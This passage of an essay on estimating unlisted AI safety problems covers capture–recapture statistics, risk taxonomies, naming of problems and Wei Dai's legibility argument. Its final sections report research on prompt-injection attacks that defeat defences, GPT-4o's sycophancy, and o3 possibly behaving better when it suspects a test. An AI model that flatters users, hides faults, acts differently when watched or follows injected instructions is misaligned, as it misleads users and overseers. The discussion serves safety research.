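|---|---|---|---|
| Problems that exist | 50 | 50 | 100 |
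| Expected on each list | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Expected on both lists | 32 | 0.5 | 32.5 |
| Expected on at least one list | 48 | 9.5 | 57.5 |
| Expected on neither list | 2 | 40.5 | 42.5 |

Capture–recapture estimates the total number of problems as 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62. The two lists contain 57.5 distinct problems, so the estimate implies that about 5 are missing, but the actual number is 42.5. The estimate is too low because almost all the problems on both lists are named. The overlap therefore reflects how thoroughly the lists cover named problems, while the formula assumes that unnamed problems are just as easy to find.

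Chao2 gives the same answer. Of the 57.5 problems on the two lists, 25 appear on exactly one list and 32.5 appear on both, so the estimated total is 57.5 + ½ × 25²/(2 × 32.5), or about 62. With two lists, the two formulas always agree if the lists are equally long; otherwise, Chao2 is slightly higher.

Applying the formula separately to named and unnamed problems would remove the error. It gives 40 × 40 / 32 = 50 for named problems and 5 × 5 / 0.5 = 50 for unnamed ones, both correct. But the 0.5 is an expected overlap, and there is a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that the lists share no unnamed problems, in which case the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

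#### Why the estimate is a lower bound

Let *p* be the chance that a list includes a particular problem, which may differ from one problem to the next, and let Σ mean a sum over all problems. The expected number on both lists is Σ*p*², the expected number on the first list only is Σ*p*(1 − *p*), and the expected number on neither is Σ(1 − *p*)². Capture–recapture in effect estimates the last of these from the other two. A standard result in mathematics, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, guarantees that

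(Σ*p*(1 − *p*))² / Σ*p*² ≤ Σ(1 − *p*)².

The left side is the formula's estimate of the number of missing problems, and the right side is the actual number. They are equal only if every problem has the same chance of being listed. In the example, the left side is 12.5²/32.5, or 4.8, and the right side is 42.5. The bound requires independent lists and holds for expected values, so a single pair of lists can still overestimate the number by chance.

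Using more lists greatly improves the estimate. The next table shows the Chao2 estimates calculated from the expected counts, for the same 100 problems and probabilities.

| Lists | Distinct problems found | Chao2 total | Seem to be missing | Really missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 4.8 | 42.5 |
| 5 | 70.5 | 88.5 | 18.0 | 29.5 |
| 10 | 82.6 | 100.0 | 17.4 | 17.4 |

By the tenth list, nearly every named problem has appeared many times, so the problems found only once or twice are almost all unnamed. Chao2 uses these to estimate the number of missing problems, which are equally hard to find, and gets the total right. The estimate is this accurate only because all the unnamed problems in the example have the same probability of being listed. If 20 of them had no chance of being listed, perhaps because nobody who could notice them ever makes a list, no number of lists would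 reveal them.

Good–Turing answers a different question, and its answer can be reassuring for the wrong reason. On a third list in this example, only about 13% of the entries would be new, although 42.5% of all problems are still missing. Most entries on any list are problems that are easy to think of. Someone who reads one catalogue after another and keeps meeting familiar risks may conclude that the catalogues are nearly complete, when they have mostly learned which risks have names. (With only two lists, the formula itself gives 25/90, or 28%, because it compares each list with just one other. This distortion fades as the number of lists grows.)

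### Bugs as species

Software testers have used these estimates under better conditions. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it fail. If it finds nothing for a week, the tester needs to know whether to stop. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as a sampled animal whose species is, for example, the path it takes through the program's code. The number of paths that only one or two inputs have taken then indicates how many paths remain undiscovered. The same reasoning gives the chance that the next input will reveal something new, so even a long search that finds no vulnerability provides some information about the remaining risk.

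Böhme ran a popular fuzzer, AFL, on six security-critical programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates had reasonably low bias and high precision, and both improved as the fuzzer generated more inputs. This was encouraging because AFL breaks one of the usual assumptions by choosing new inputs partly based on the results of earlier ones, much as the author of a risk list reads earlier lists.

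The result doesn't transfer easily to AI risks. Böhme mentions that Google's fuzzing service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day, whereas risk lists number in the dozens. The experiments tested a model in which every input belongs to exactly one species, but a risk list contains many problems at once. That fits a second model, which Böhme describes but did not test in those experiments. The estimates also cover only behaviour the fuzzer can reach. Similarly, counting the problems that a panel mentions only once can't reveal problems that none of its members could notice.

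This last limit matters when people use a language model to brainstorm risks. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses systems that generate ideas, check them and retrain on the ones they accept. It shows that applying Good–Turing to one batch of outputs measures how much variety the batch missed, not how many valid discoveries remain. A model asked a thousand times for AI risks may start repeating itself because it has run out of the ideas it tends to produce. The estimate would then fall towards zero regardless of how many risks remained unlisted.

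Software inspection is closer to compiling risk lists, because a few people do the searching. Several reviewers read the same design or code separately, and a manager uses the overlap in their findings to decide whether it needs another inspection. If one reviewer finds 20 defects and another finds 15, including 10 that the first also found (invented numbers), the estimated total is 30. Together they have found 25, so about 5 remain. Estimates from few reviewers tend to be too low because, as in the worked example, everyone finds the obvious defects and hardly anyone finds the subtle ones. But a software team can check its estimate later, because many missed defects turn up in testing or use. An overlooked AI risk may take years to become apparent, and people may then attribute its effects to something else.

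### Two teams look for hazards in one clinic

A hospital study is a closer parallel. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues had two groups look for hazards in the same London service, which monitors patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One used SWIFT, structured brainstorming in which a facilitator asks "what if" questions about each step of the work. The other used HFMEA, in which the group considers how each step could fail and rates each failure for likelihood and severity. SWIFT took two hours and HFMEA took six, including a lunch break.

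The SWIFT group found 61 risks and the HFMEA group found 72. Only 17 of the SWIFT risks had a full match on the other list, and 11 more had a partial match. Counting each partial match as half a match, Potts and colleagues used Chapman's formula to estimate that 190 risks may exist. Together the groups had found about 110 distinct risks, so roughly 80 seemed to be missing from both lists.

That figure is much less certain than it looks. Potts and colleagues report that HFMEA found 37% of the SWIFT risks, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 49%. That interval alone would allow a total of about 150 to 280. The choice of matching rule affects the estimate nearly as much. The table below shows the estimate recalculated from their counts, using the average of the matches in the two directions because one SWIFT risk sometimes corresponded to two HFMEA risks.

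| How a partial match counts | Shared risks | Distinct risks found | Estimated total | Seem to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 16.5 | 117 | 258 | 141 |
| As half a match | 22.75 | 110 | 190 | 79 |
| As a full match | 29 | 104 | 150 | 46 |

A stricter rule for matching hazards triples the estimated number missing, even though the lists themselves stay the same. It also wasn't obvious which rule to use. When two of the researchers first compared the lists separately, their agreement was only moderate (kappa 0.48), and they added a category for partial matches because both had found cases that were neither "match" nor "no match". In one such case, the HFMEA list included a failure to identify patients' special requirements, and the SWIFT list included being unaware of their transport needs.

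Some of the missing risks were serious. The HFMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 hazards that it thought needed further analysis, and none of these had a full match on the SWIFT list. Seven had no match, including recording the wrong dose and failing to make sure the patient understood a new dose.

#### Hazards that both groups missed

Potts and colleagues also compared the lists with earlier safety work in the same service, a comparison that is rarely possible with AI risks. The earlier work had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a key danger, but both lists largely omitted it. The earlier work had also treated patients' understanding of their treatment as a central safety issue. The SWIFT group did not record this at all. The HFMEA group "parked" its discussion of this because it did not fit the structure of the exercise, although its list did include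 the failure to make sure that a patient understood a new dose. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinic takes blood samples.

Both groups worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks, which covered only steps under the service's direct control. A hazard outside the diagram therefore had little chance of getting onto either list, so the overlap could not reveal it. The estimate of 190 is best read as a rough lower bound on the number of hazards that a group using that diagram might find. Two AI risk lists that start from the same taxonomy would have the same weakness.

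Of the 62 studies covered by *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 used a single method. Most of these teams could not have made even a rough estimate of how many hazards they had missed, because that requires measuring the overlap between at least two lists.

### Could AI risk catalogues supply the data?

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, searched for documents that classify AI risks and copied every risk into a public database, usually called the MIT AI Risk Repository. The March 2026 version has 1,725 entries from 74 documents. The team sorted 1,506 of the entries into 24 subdomains, such as "overreliance and unsafe use", and recorded which documents mention each subdomain, which is the kind of data Chao2 requires.

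The average document covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none covers more than 20. The rarest subdomain is AI welfare and rights, which appears in two documents, followed by risks from many AI systems interacting, which appears in five. No subdomain appears in exactly one document, so *Q*₁ is 0 and the Chao2 estimate is 24 subdomains in total, which, taken literally, means that none are missing from the list.

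But this result comes from how Slattery and colleagues made the categories. They started from an existing taxonomy and revised it until it fit the risks they had collected. An unusual risk that only one document mentions will usually be placed in a broader subdomain, so it no longer counts as a risk mentioned only once. If the family mediator's remark about apologies were in the database, it would probably go under overreliance or loss of human agency, each of which appears in about a third of the documents.

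Treating all 1,725 entries as separate problems makes the estimate absurdly high instead. Each problem then appears only once, so *Q*₂ is 0. In that case, statisticians replace *Q*₁²/(2*Q*₂) with *Q*₁(*Q*₁ − 1)/(2(*Q*₂ + 1)), and Chao2 gives a total of about 1.5 million. Estimates of the number of missing problems from the same database can therefore range from zero to more than a million, depending on how finely someone divides the problems.

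The repository's history allows a small test of the adjusted formula. The original search ended with 43 documents. In the current table, 23 of the 24 subdomains appear in those documents, and only AI welfare appears exactly once. With *Q*₁ = 1 and *Q*₂ = 0, the formula again estimates that nothing is missing. Yet the 24th subdomain, multi-agent risks, was missing, because all five documents that mention it were added later. The test has two limitations. Coders may have put earlier remarks about interacting systems under another heading. Also, all five documents appeared close to or after the original search, as AI agents were becoming more common, so the number of problems may have been growing, while the formula assumes it is fixed.

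Slattery and colleagues point out the subdomains that few documents mention, but they do not estimate how many risks all the documents miss. Any such estimate from their data would have to account for copying and mismatched categories.

#### Authors who copy from each other

Capture–recapture requires independent lists, but people who write risk taxonomies normally read the earlier ones. Of the 74 documents, 20 are narrative reviews or surveys of existing literature and 7 are systematic reviews. Copying increases the overlap between lists, which makes the estimated total too low.

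Two taxonomies by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, from 2021 and 2022, cover the same 13 subdomains, so the formula gives a total of 13 × 13 / 13 = 13 and misses the other 11. These two are clearly not independent, since largely the same people wrote them. But the 2021 document is also the most cited in the repository, and many later authors must have borrowed from it in ways that are harder to see.

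Some lists also overlap too little. One document in the repository covers only interacting AI systems, and another, on harm to animals, is counted only under environmental harm. They share no subdomain, so a formula that divides by their overlap is undefined. An author who deliberately leaves out familiar risks to add something new would also make the overlap too small. The lower bound no longer holds in such cases, because the overlap may be small because the lists cover different topics, rather than because many problems remain undiscovered.

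#### Lists that divide one problem differently

Two lists can contain the same problem without sharing an entry. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) compares how existing frameworks organise risks. IBM's AI Risk Atlas groups them by stage in a system's life, a Chinese government framework by the source of the risk, and others by the type of harm. One list might therefore include poor training data and another unfair hiring, even though both entries describe parts of the same chain of events.

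Even a familiar risk is hard to match across frameworks. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared their entry for leaks of personal data with seven other frameworks. They judged four to be exact matches, two to be close and one, the EU's AI Act, to be narrow, so the risk appears in four, six or seven of them, depending on how close a match must be to count. Their taxonomy distinguishes three kinds of leak: the model reveals data that a user gave it, reproduces data from its training, or passes data from one customer to another. A list with a separate entry for each would have three problems where theirs has one. They also broadened the entry between two versions of the taxonomy and renamed it "sensitive information leakage".

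Splitting tends to increase the number of problems that appear only once, which inflates the estimate, while merging hides rare problems inside common ones and lowers it. These errors may partly cancel out, but nobody can assume they do. In the repository, one person coded each entry, and the team says it has not yet tested whether outsiders would sort risks the same way. The 219 entries left out of the 24 subdomains are also a concern because some were too vague to code, and a problem without a name is likely to seem vague.

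### A more credible estimate

An analyst could still use the repository by ignoring its subdomains and working from the entries. The analyst would first select documents that have a similar scope, share no authors and don't draw on one another, which might leave ten or fewer of the 74. Lists from experts who answered separately before seeing any catalogue would be better still. Two people would then match the entries by cause and outcome, without knowing which documents they came from, and the analyst would publish the estimate under both a strict and a loose matching rule. If the two totals were 150 and 260, as in the London clinic, readers would see that much of the uncertainty came from how a problem was defined.

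The analyst could test the estimate by calculating it from some of the lists and checking it against the rest. Suppose six lists contain 70 distinct problems, and Chao2 suggests a total of 100. If the four held-out lists add 45 new problems, the estimate was too low, and the analyst can look at what kind of problem it missed. A successful prediction would be weaker evidence about the estimate's accuracy, because the held-out lists come from the same literature and could share its blind spots. A more informative test would use lists written by people outside that literature, such as mediators, teachers or accident investigators, and count how many of the problems they list appear in the published catalogues.

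## Giving a problem a name and a measure, and what that changes

A mediator or teacher who wrote such a list might include a problem that people have put up with for years without a word for it. Without a word, people find it hard to complain about the problem, search for it or count it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker examines this situation in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), with sexual harassment as one of her main examples.

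### Why a name can come late

Carmita Wood worked at Cornell University for eight years. A senior physicist there repeatedly touched her and once cornered her in a lift and kissed her. The strain made her ill, and she resigned in 1974 after failing to get a transfer. When she applied for unemployment benefit, an official asked why she had left. She did not know how to describe what had happened, so she gave "personal reasons", and the state turned down her claim.

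The next year, Wood met a group of women who discovered that they had all been through something similar at work. They planned a public meeting and needed a term for the posters. "Sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion" did not seem right, because the women wanted to cover subtle as well as blatant behaviour. They settled on "sexual harassment". Fricker takes this history from a memoir by the journalist Susan Brownmiller.

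Fricker calls such a gap hermeneutical injustice. It occurs when an important part of someone's experience is hard for her and others to understand because people like her have had too little say in forming society's shared concepts. In the early 1970s, few women were judges, editors, politicians or professors. The physicist lacked the concept too, but this did not harm him and helped him avoid blame. Fricker distinguishes this injustice from bad luck, such as an illness that doctors do not yet understand.

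Rebecca Mason (2011), in *Two Kinds of Unknowing*, objects that women in Wood's position may have understood their treatment well enough among themselves, and that it was people in power who failed to understand it. Anyone searching for unnamed problems needs to know whether the people affected already have their own words for them. If so, an interviewer can ask for those words. Otherwise, the interviewer has to collect descriptions of events and notice that they are alike.

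Without a concept, people may also misclassify a problem. Paulette Barnes lost her job at the US Environmental Protection Agency after refusing an affair with her supervisor, and she sued for sex discrimination. In 1974, a judge dismissed the case as the product of an "inharmonious personal relationship". An appeals court reversed the decision in 1977, two years after Wood's group chose the term "sexual harassment". But Barnes sued before the term existed, so it cannot explain why women began to fight such cases.

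*Undone Science* (2010), by Scott Frickel and colleagues, looks at institutions instead of concepts. It studies research that nobody funds or finishes, although campaigners or community groups think it is needed. In one case, people living beside petrochemical plants in Louisiana use buckets to take air samples when the smell is bad. Each sample covers a few minutes, but the official limits apply to averages over much longer periods, so the samples cannot show a breach. Official monitoring tends to average out the short peaks that worry the residents. In another case, campaigners asked whether to phase out chlorinated chemicals as a class, while regulators and scientists were used to assessing one chemical at a time.

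Some of this applies to AI safety. The people who see the effects of AI on users, such as mediators and teachers, have little say in the terms safety researchers use. A benchmark can also work like the Louisiana air limits, because researchers may disregard results it does not cover.

But Wood's experience was real before anyone named it, and other women recognised it as soon as they heard it described. Many AI safety problems concern systems that nobody has built, so nobody can recognise the problems from experience, and a name for such a problem may turn out to refer to nothing. Well-paid researchers who overlook a problem are more like Fricker's unlucky patient than like Wood, unless they overlooked it because they excluded other people from the field. The groups in *Undone Science* could already say what they wanted someone to study, so their cases help explain why a problem that some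 people have noticed gets no research, but not why a problem goes unnoticed.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They argue that people influence the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and buying things, and partly because these systems need them as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, the systems have less reason to serve people. Losing influence over one system can then reduce people's influence over another. For example, a government that no longer depends on taxes from wages may pay less attention to voters who have lost their jobs. This can happen without a dramatic advance in AI or a hostile AI system.

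Kulveit and colleagues say their argument generalises earlier work on how AI could affect particular systems. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz had studied how AI might leave workers worse off if governments do not share out the gains, and Levin Brinkmann and colleagues had studied how machines change the way culture develops and spreads. Christiano's *What failure looks like* had also ended with people losing real influence over society. The 2025 paper connected these ideas and contrasted the result with a sudden AI takeover.

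#### What followed the name

By August 2026 the idea had critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines a group of gradual scenarios, including those in the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and in three others dated 2025, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Joshua Krook, and Ishizaki and Sugiyama. According to the critique, they all assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. Krook explicitly aligns his argument with the gradual disempowerment thesis.

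The name does not explain all of this literature, because Kasirzadeh had posted a version of her paper in January 2024, a year before Kulveit and colleagues introduced their term. She called the danger "accumulative" risk. AI systems were also improving quickly during this period, which could have led several people to the same worry independently.

One way to estimate the name's effect is to compare the growth in papers that describe the process, whatever they call it, with the growth in papers on a similar process that still has no name. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first group grew from 10 papers in 2024 to 30 in 2026, and the second from 10 to 24. If the two groups would otherwise have grown alike, the name accounts for about 6 of the 20 extra papers. Counting only papers that use the term could overstate the effect, because that count would start from zero and include work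 that people might have done anyway.

The shared name can also hide differences. In Kasirzadeh's account, AI gradually weakens economic and political systems until they are likely to collapse. Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that slowly stop serving people but might keep running smoothly. A test of how well an economy withstands shocks could detect the first process and miss the second.

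The name "gradual disempowerment" also hasn't persuaded everyone that the problem is serious. In the comments on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, one commenter called the problem illegible and said it would remain even if researchers solved alignment. Another replied that it was legible to some groups and not to others. That commenter recalled that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found it obvious, while the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought it was not an issue if alignment or control succeeded. The two sides agree on what the term means but disagree about whether solving alignment or control would also solve gradual disempowerment.

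#### Proposed measures

*Gradual Disempowerment* calls for more data and suggests several indicators, including AI's share of GDP, the share of popular content that AI produces, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand the law. All of these are hard to interpret. Legislation was growing more complex long before language models, and statistical agencies do not report AI's share of GDP separately.

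In January 2026, *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, used a different kind of measure. Two of the four researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that a conversation could distort a user's view of reality, lead the user to make value judgements that were not really their own, or lead to actions that conflicted with the user's values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. In some of these conversations, Claude wrote a complete personal message, and the user appeared to send it word for word.

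That last pattern resembles the mediator's worry about apologies, but it is only distantly related to the economy or the state. A company could eliminate every such conversation while employers and governments still needed people less and less. The study therefore measures only one way people may lose control of their own lives. By 2026 there was still no accepted measure of the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which whole institutions stop depending on people.

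### Is it better to explain a problem than to solve one?

Dai argues that helping leaders understand an obscure problem can be worth more than solving a problem they already understand. The argument concerns AI systems powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival, and it can be set out in five steps:

1. Company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to deploy such a system, or let others do so, while a safety problem they understand looks unsolved.
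2. They may well deploy it despite an unsolved problem they do not understand.
3. Solving a problem they understand therefore brings deployment forward, which leaves less time to work on the obscure ones.
4. Making an obscure problem understandable gives leaders a reason to wait until someone solves it.
5. If the work is equally tractable, making obscure problems understandable is therefore worth more than solving problems that leaders already understand.

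Dai also ranks making an obscure problem legible above trying to solve it directly, because researchers are unlikely to find a solution and get developers to adopt it while few people see the need for one. He calls succeeding in making a problem highly legible "almost as good as solving it".

For example, suppose a dangerous system will be ready in 2030. Leaders know of two open problems, which researchers will solve in 2032 and 2035, but not of a third, more obscure problem that will take until 2040. They will deploy in 2035, five years too early. If extra effort solves the later known problem by 2031, they will deploy in 2032, eight years too early. If someone instead makes the obscure problem clear to them, they will wait until 2040.

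The example also shows a limit of the third step. Work on an understood problem brings deployment forward only if that problem is the last thing holding it up. Solving the earlier problem in 2031 instead of 2032 doesn't bring deployment forward, because leaders are still waiting for the other one to be solved.

#### Dai's examples

Several readers complained that the essay gave no examples of illegible problems. Dai replied that most people would not understand a true example or would dismiss it as unreal, which could distract from the general argument. He then published a list of the problems he had tried to explain over the years.

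*Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* also includes dangers from human nature as well as AI design. One is that human morality may often be the product of competition for status, which exaggerates some arbitrary part of what people value, with frightening results. An AI that faithfully adopted such a morality could do great harm. Another is that AI may give people enormous power, such as control of space colonies or virtual worlds, which could corrupt their values or reveal how bad those values already were. Dai also lists strategic problems, including that a short pause in AI development may achieve little if AI can go wrong in many independent ways, because researchers would have time to deal with only a few of them.

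A commenter on Dai's essay proposed four reasons why a problem may be illegible: it affects only future systems, takes a long chain of reasoning to understand, conflicts with a mistaken assumption about current systems, or is emotionally or politically inconvenient. A name gives people a way to refer to any of these problems, but it won't shorten the reasoning needed to understand them or make an inconvenient conclusion more welcome.

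Publishing an explanation may not be enough either. Dai has urged philosophers to spend less time trying to solve these problems directly and more time explaining them to AI researchers, decision-makers and the public. Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that the field wanted such work, and thought it probably wouldn't affect deployment unless its author also met the right people and persuaded them to take it seriously. Dai described his essay as partly a response to that view.

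#### Would leaders wait?

Many of the replies to Dai dispute the first step. One commenter doubted it because of the Pentagon's contract with xAI. Another discussed Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose argument about power-seeking AI came up earlier. Dai had said that his essay grew out of the bad feeling he had when he heard Carlsmith would join Anthropic to work on alignment. The commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would slow down because of a poor model specification, a written account of how its model should behave. In the commenter's view, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon without Carlsmith, but with a worse specification.

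A third commenter pointed out that software companies have rushed their releases ever since they could update programs on their own servers. They expect users to find the faults, and plan to fix them later.

Dai answered that his argument still works if it refers to the problems likely to hold up deployment, whether or not leaders understand them. This change protects the claim that solving such a problem leaves less time before deployment. But it weakens the case for explaining obscure problems, because leaders may come to understand a problem and deploy anyway. Dai's examples of problems that do hold up deployment are quite narrow. They include "wokeness" for xAI and, for most companies, a model that says it wants to cause human extinction or that helps with terrorism.

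If leaders rarely wait, the ranking could reverse. In the example above, explaining the obscure problem delays deployment by five years, but if there were only a 10% chance that leaders would wait, the expected delay would be six months. Researchers who solved a known problem that leaders were going to ignore would make the system safer without bringing its release forward.

#### Are the obscure problems the important ones?

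The commenter who cited the Pentagon contract also suggested that legible problems may tend to be the important ones, and suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason. If so, Dai's essay could draw scarce researchers away from urgent work and towards fruitless speculation.

Dai pointed to his earlier list of AI problems for philosophers, and to a philosopher who thought the problems were important but saw little interest in them among AI researchers. The commenter replied that most of them could wait until after people had built a powerful AI, as long as it accepted correction. Dai then linked to a description of his worry about human morality. The commenter acknowledged the difficulty because somebody would have to decide when and how to correct the AI, and the public might demand changes for the worse.

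Neither side had any data on whether obscure problems matter less. To find out, someone would have to judge a problem's importance independently of how easy it is to explain.

Another critic argued that the best time to work on many dangers is just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can demonstrate them in experiments. By then, problems will be easier both to understand and to solve. Dai assumes the two kinds of work are equally tractable when comparing them, so the comparison will seldom apply if problems usually become legible and tractable together.

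After reading the essay, a commenter who had spent time thinking about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from AI wrote that they now cared slightly less about protecting against them.

#### When one problem depends on another

Work on an understood problem may also be necessary for work on an obscure one. Dai attributes this argument to Paul Christiano in a footnote to *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, reconstructing it from earlier debates about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. In this argument, researchers will eventually need methods that still work when AI is too capable for people to supervise directly, and aligning current models with RLHF could build the knowledge and skills to develop those methods.

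Dai partly answers by questioning whether current approaches to the harder task are promising. He also says he would ask Christiano whether even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. This second point doesn't disprove the dependency, since those problems could have prerequisites of their own. Researchers would have to check case by case whether the harder work can start without the easier work.

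John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, also used RLHF as his main example, but he thinks that progress on legible problems often makes illegible ones worse. He didn't explain how in his comment, but a model trained on human approval might learn to hide faults that people would otherwise have noticed. Christiano and Wentworth therefore disagree about the effects of RLHF itself, whatever leaders use to decide when to deploy.

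Wentworth was less worried that progress on known problems would give people false confidence. He distrusts arguments of the form "this improvement is harmful because others will react badly to it". Dai replied that the usual case against making AI more capable has the same form, since it also depends on somebody deploying the system before it is safe. Wentworth thought the two differed because capabilities research directly involves building something dangerous.

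#### A movement around one problem

Some commenters thought that safety researchers already acted on Dai's argument. One of them, interstice, gave the example of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had turned from research to explaining the dangers of AI to the public. Dai agreed that some people reasoned this way implicitly, but he thought MIRI's focus on AI takeover caused by misalignment was suboptimal. If there were a breakthrough in alignment, the public and policymakers would see no further reason to hold AI back, even though many other problems would remain.

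In a later post in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai extended this worry to problems other than takeover. Protecting the welfare of AI systems may require understanding consciousness, and defending people against AI persuasion may require philosophical progress that takes decades. Dai fears that a movement to solve such problems will encourage overconfidence unless its founders say early on that a long pause in AI development may be necessary. This complicates the fourth step of his argument, because people who learn about a problem may also learn that a team is working on it and conclude that there is no need to wait.

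Dai also doubts that anyone can explain every important problem in time. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, he describes an alternative he considered in a discussion with commenter Will Petillo. Decision-makers could learn that there are probably important problems that neither they nor their advisers understand, and that deciding only on the basis of the problems they know about is therefore very risky. This would not require naming each problem. But a leader who accepts the warning still needs a rule for when to stop waiting, and even the better estimates of how many problems remain unlisted are too rough to base one on.

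Dai's main hope is that future AI advisers will understand what human leaders do not. In a 2026 interview with Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, he discussed whether AI systems' philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. If their competence does lag, the advisers will arrive too late to help with many of the problems on his list. The interview notes describe illegible problems as vital issues that hardly anyone is aware of. Dai's original definition is broader and also covers problems that are familiar to researchers but obscure to leaders.

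### What a metric adds

Once a problem has a name, people can try to count it, but the count depends on how they word the question. Ilies, Hauserman and colleagues (2003) combined the results of many American surveys on sexual harassment at work. On average, 24% of women said yes when a survey asked directly whether they had experienced it, while 58% reported potentially harassing behaviour when a survey described specific acts. Some of those acts may not have amounted to harassment, and some women may not have applied the word to what happened to them. Someone who compared an earlier survey of the first kind with a later one of the second could conclude that harassment had more than doubled, even if it hadn't changed.

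With a shared measure, researchers can compare results that would otherwise have little in common. For example, AgentDojo is a benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. It contains 97 tasks and 629 security tests. Teams with different defences can run the same tests and each report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that work.

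A measure also makes the work easier to fund, because a funder can specify a result and check whether a team achieved it. Some funders pay for new measures too. The AgentDojo benchmark won a prize in SafeBench, a competition that offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks.

A well-known problem without a measure can get too little weight when a company makes a decision. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. Its later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, explains that the standard tests had looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

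This case fits Dai's first step poorly. Sycophancy already had a name, and OpenAI's staff understood it. Testers had warned that something was wrong, but their warning, unlike the favourable results, had no number attached. OpenAI then added sycophancy to its pre-release tests and promised to block launches over behaviour problems it could not yet measure well, even when the other figures looked good.

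#### What the score leaves out

A metric can also make people treat the scored part of a problem as the whole of it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) documents this in a study of 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). The defences' developers had originally reported attack success rates close to zero for most of them, but had often tested them on a fixed collection of known attacks, or with weak automated methods that took no account of the defence.

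Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence, as a real attacker would. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers, who broke every defence it covered. The original figures correctly described how the defences handled the old attacks, but a company that wanted protection from new ones could easily have misread them.

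Both results can be true. Suppose each new attack has an independent 1% chance of success. A test with 100 attacks would find about one success, and the defence would look strong. But an attacker who made 500 attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). The benchmark measures the average success rate, while the harm often depends on whether any attack succeeds.

This research also bears on Dai's argument that solving understood problems brings deployment forward. A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* cited the study by Nasr and colleagues as work on a legible problem that could support more cautious policy, because it shows that the defences keep failing. On this view, a better measure could delay deployment, although a misleadingly good score could bring it forward without solving anything.

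For some problems, the model may recognise that it is being tested. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user. Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, reports that the rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. The researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. The lower rate could therefore mean that the model had become more honest or better at spotting tests.

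Researchers often have to choose a metric before they understand a problem well, and an early choice can be hard to reverse. Once several teams have published results on one benchmark, a team that switches to another can no longer compare its work with theirs. Reviewers may also ask for results on the familiar benchmark. With a new problem such as emergent misalignment, teams still use different rules for counting misaligned answers. This makes their results harder to compare, but it leaves researchers freer to discover that the problem is actually several problems.

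The same problem could arise with the mediator's observation. In the trial described earlier, people read accounts of quarrels and judge who owes an apology. If that test became a benchmark, companies might train their assistants to coach users on similar accounts. Users' scores would rise, but they might still fail to notice when they had hurt someone, because a written account already picks out the facts that matter. Researchers could check for this by asking users' partners or colleagues, every few months, whether the user had owed an apology without realising it. If benchmark scores rose but these reports did not improve, researchers would know the benchmark had stopped tracking what the mediator saw.
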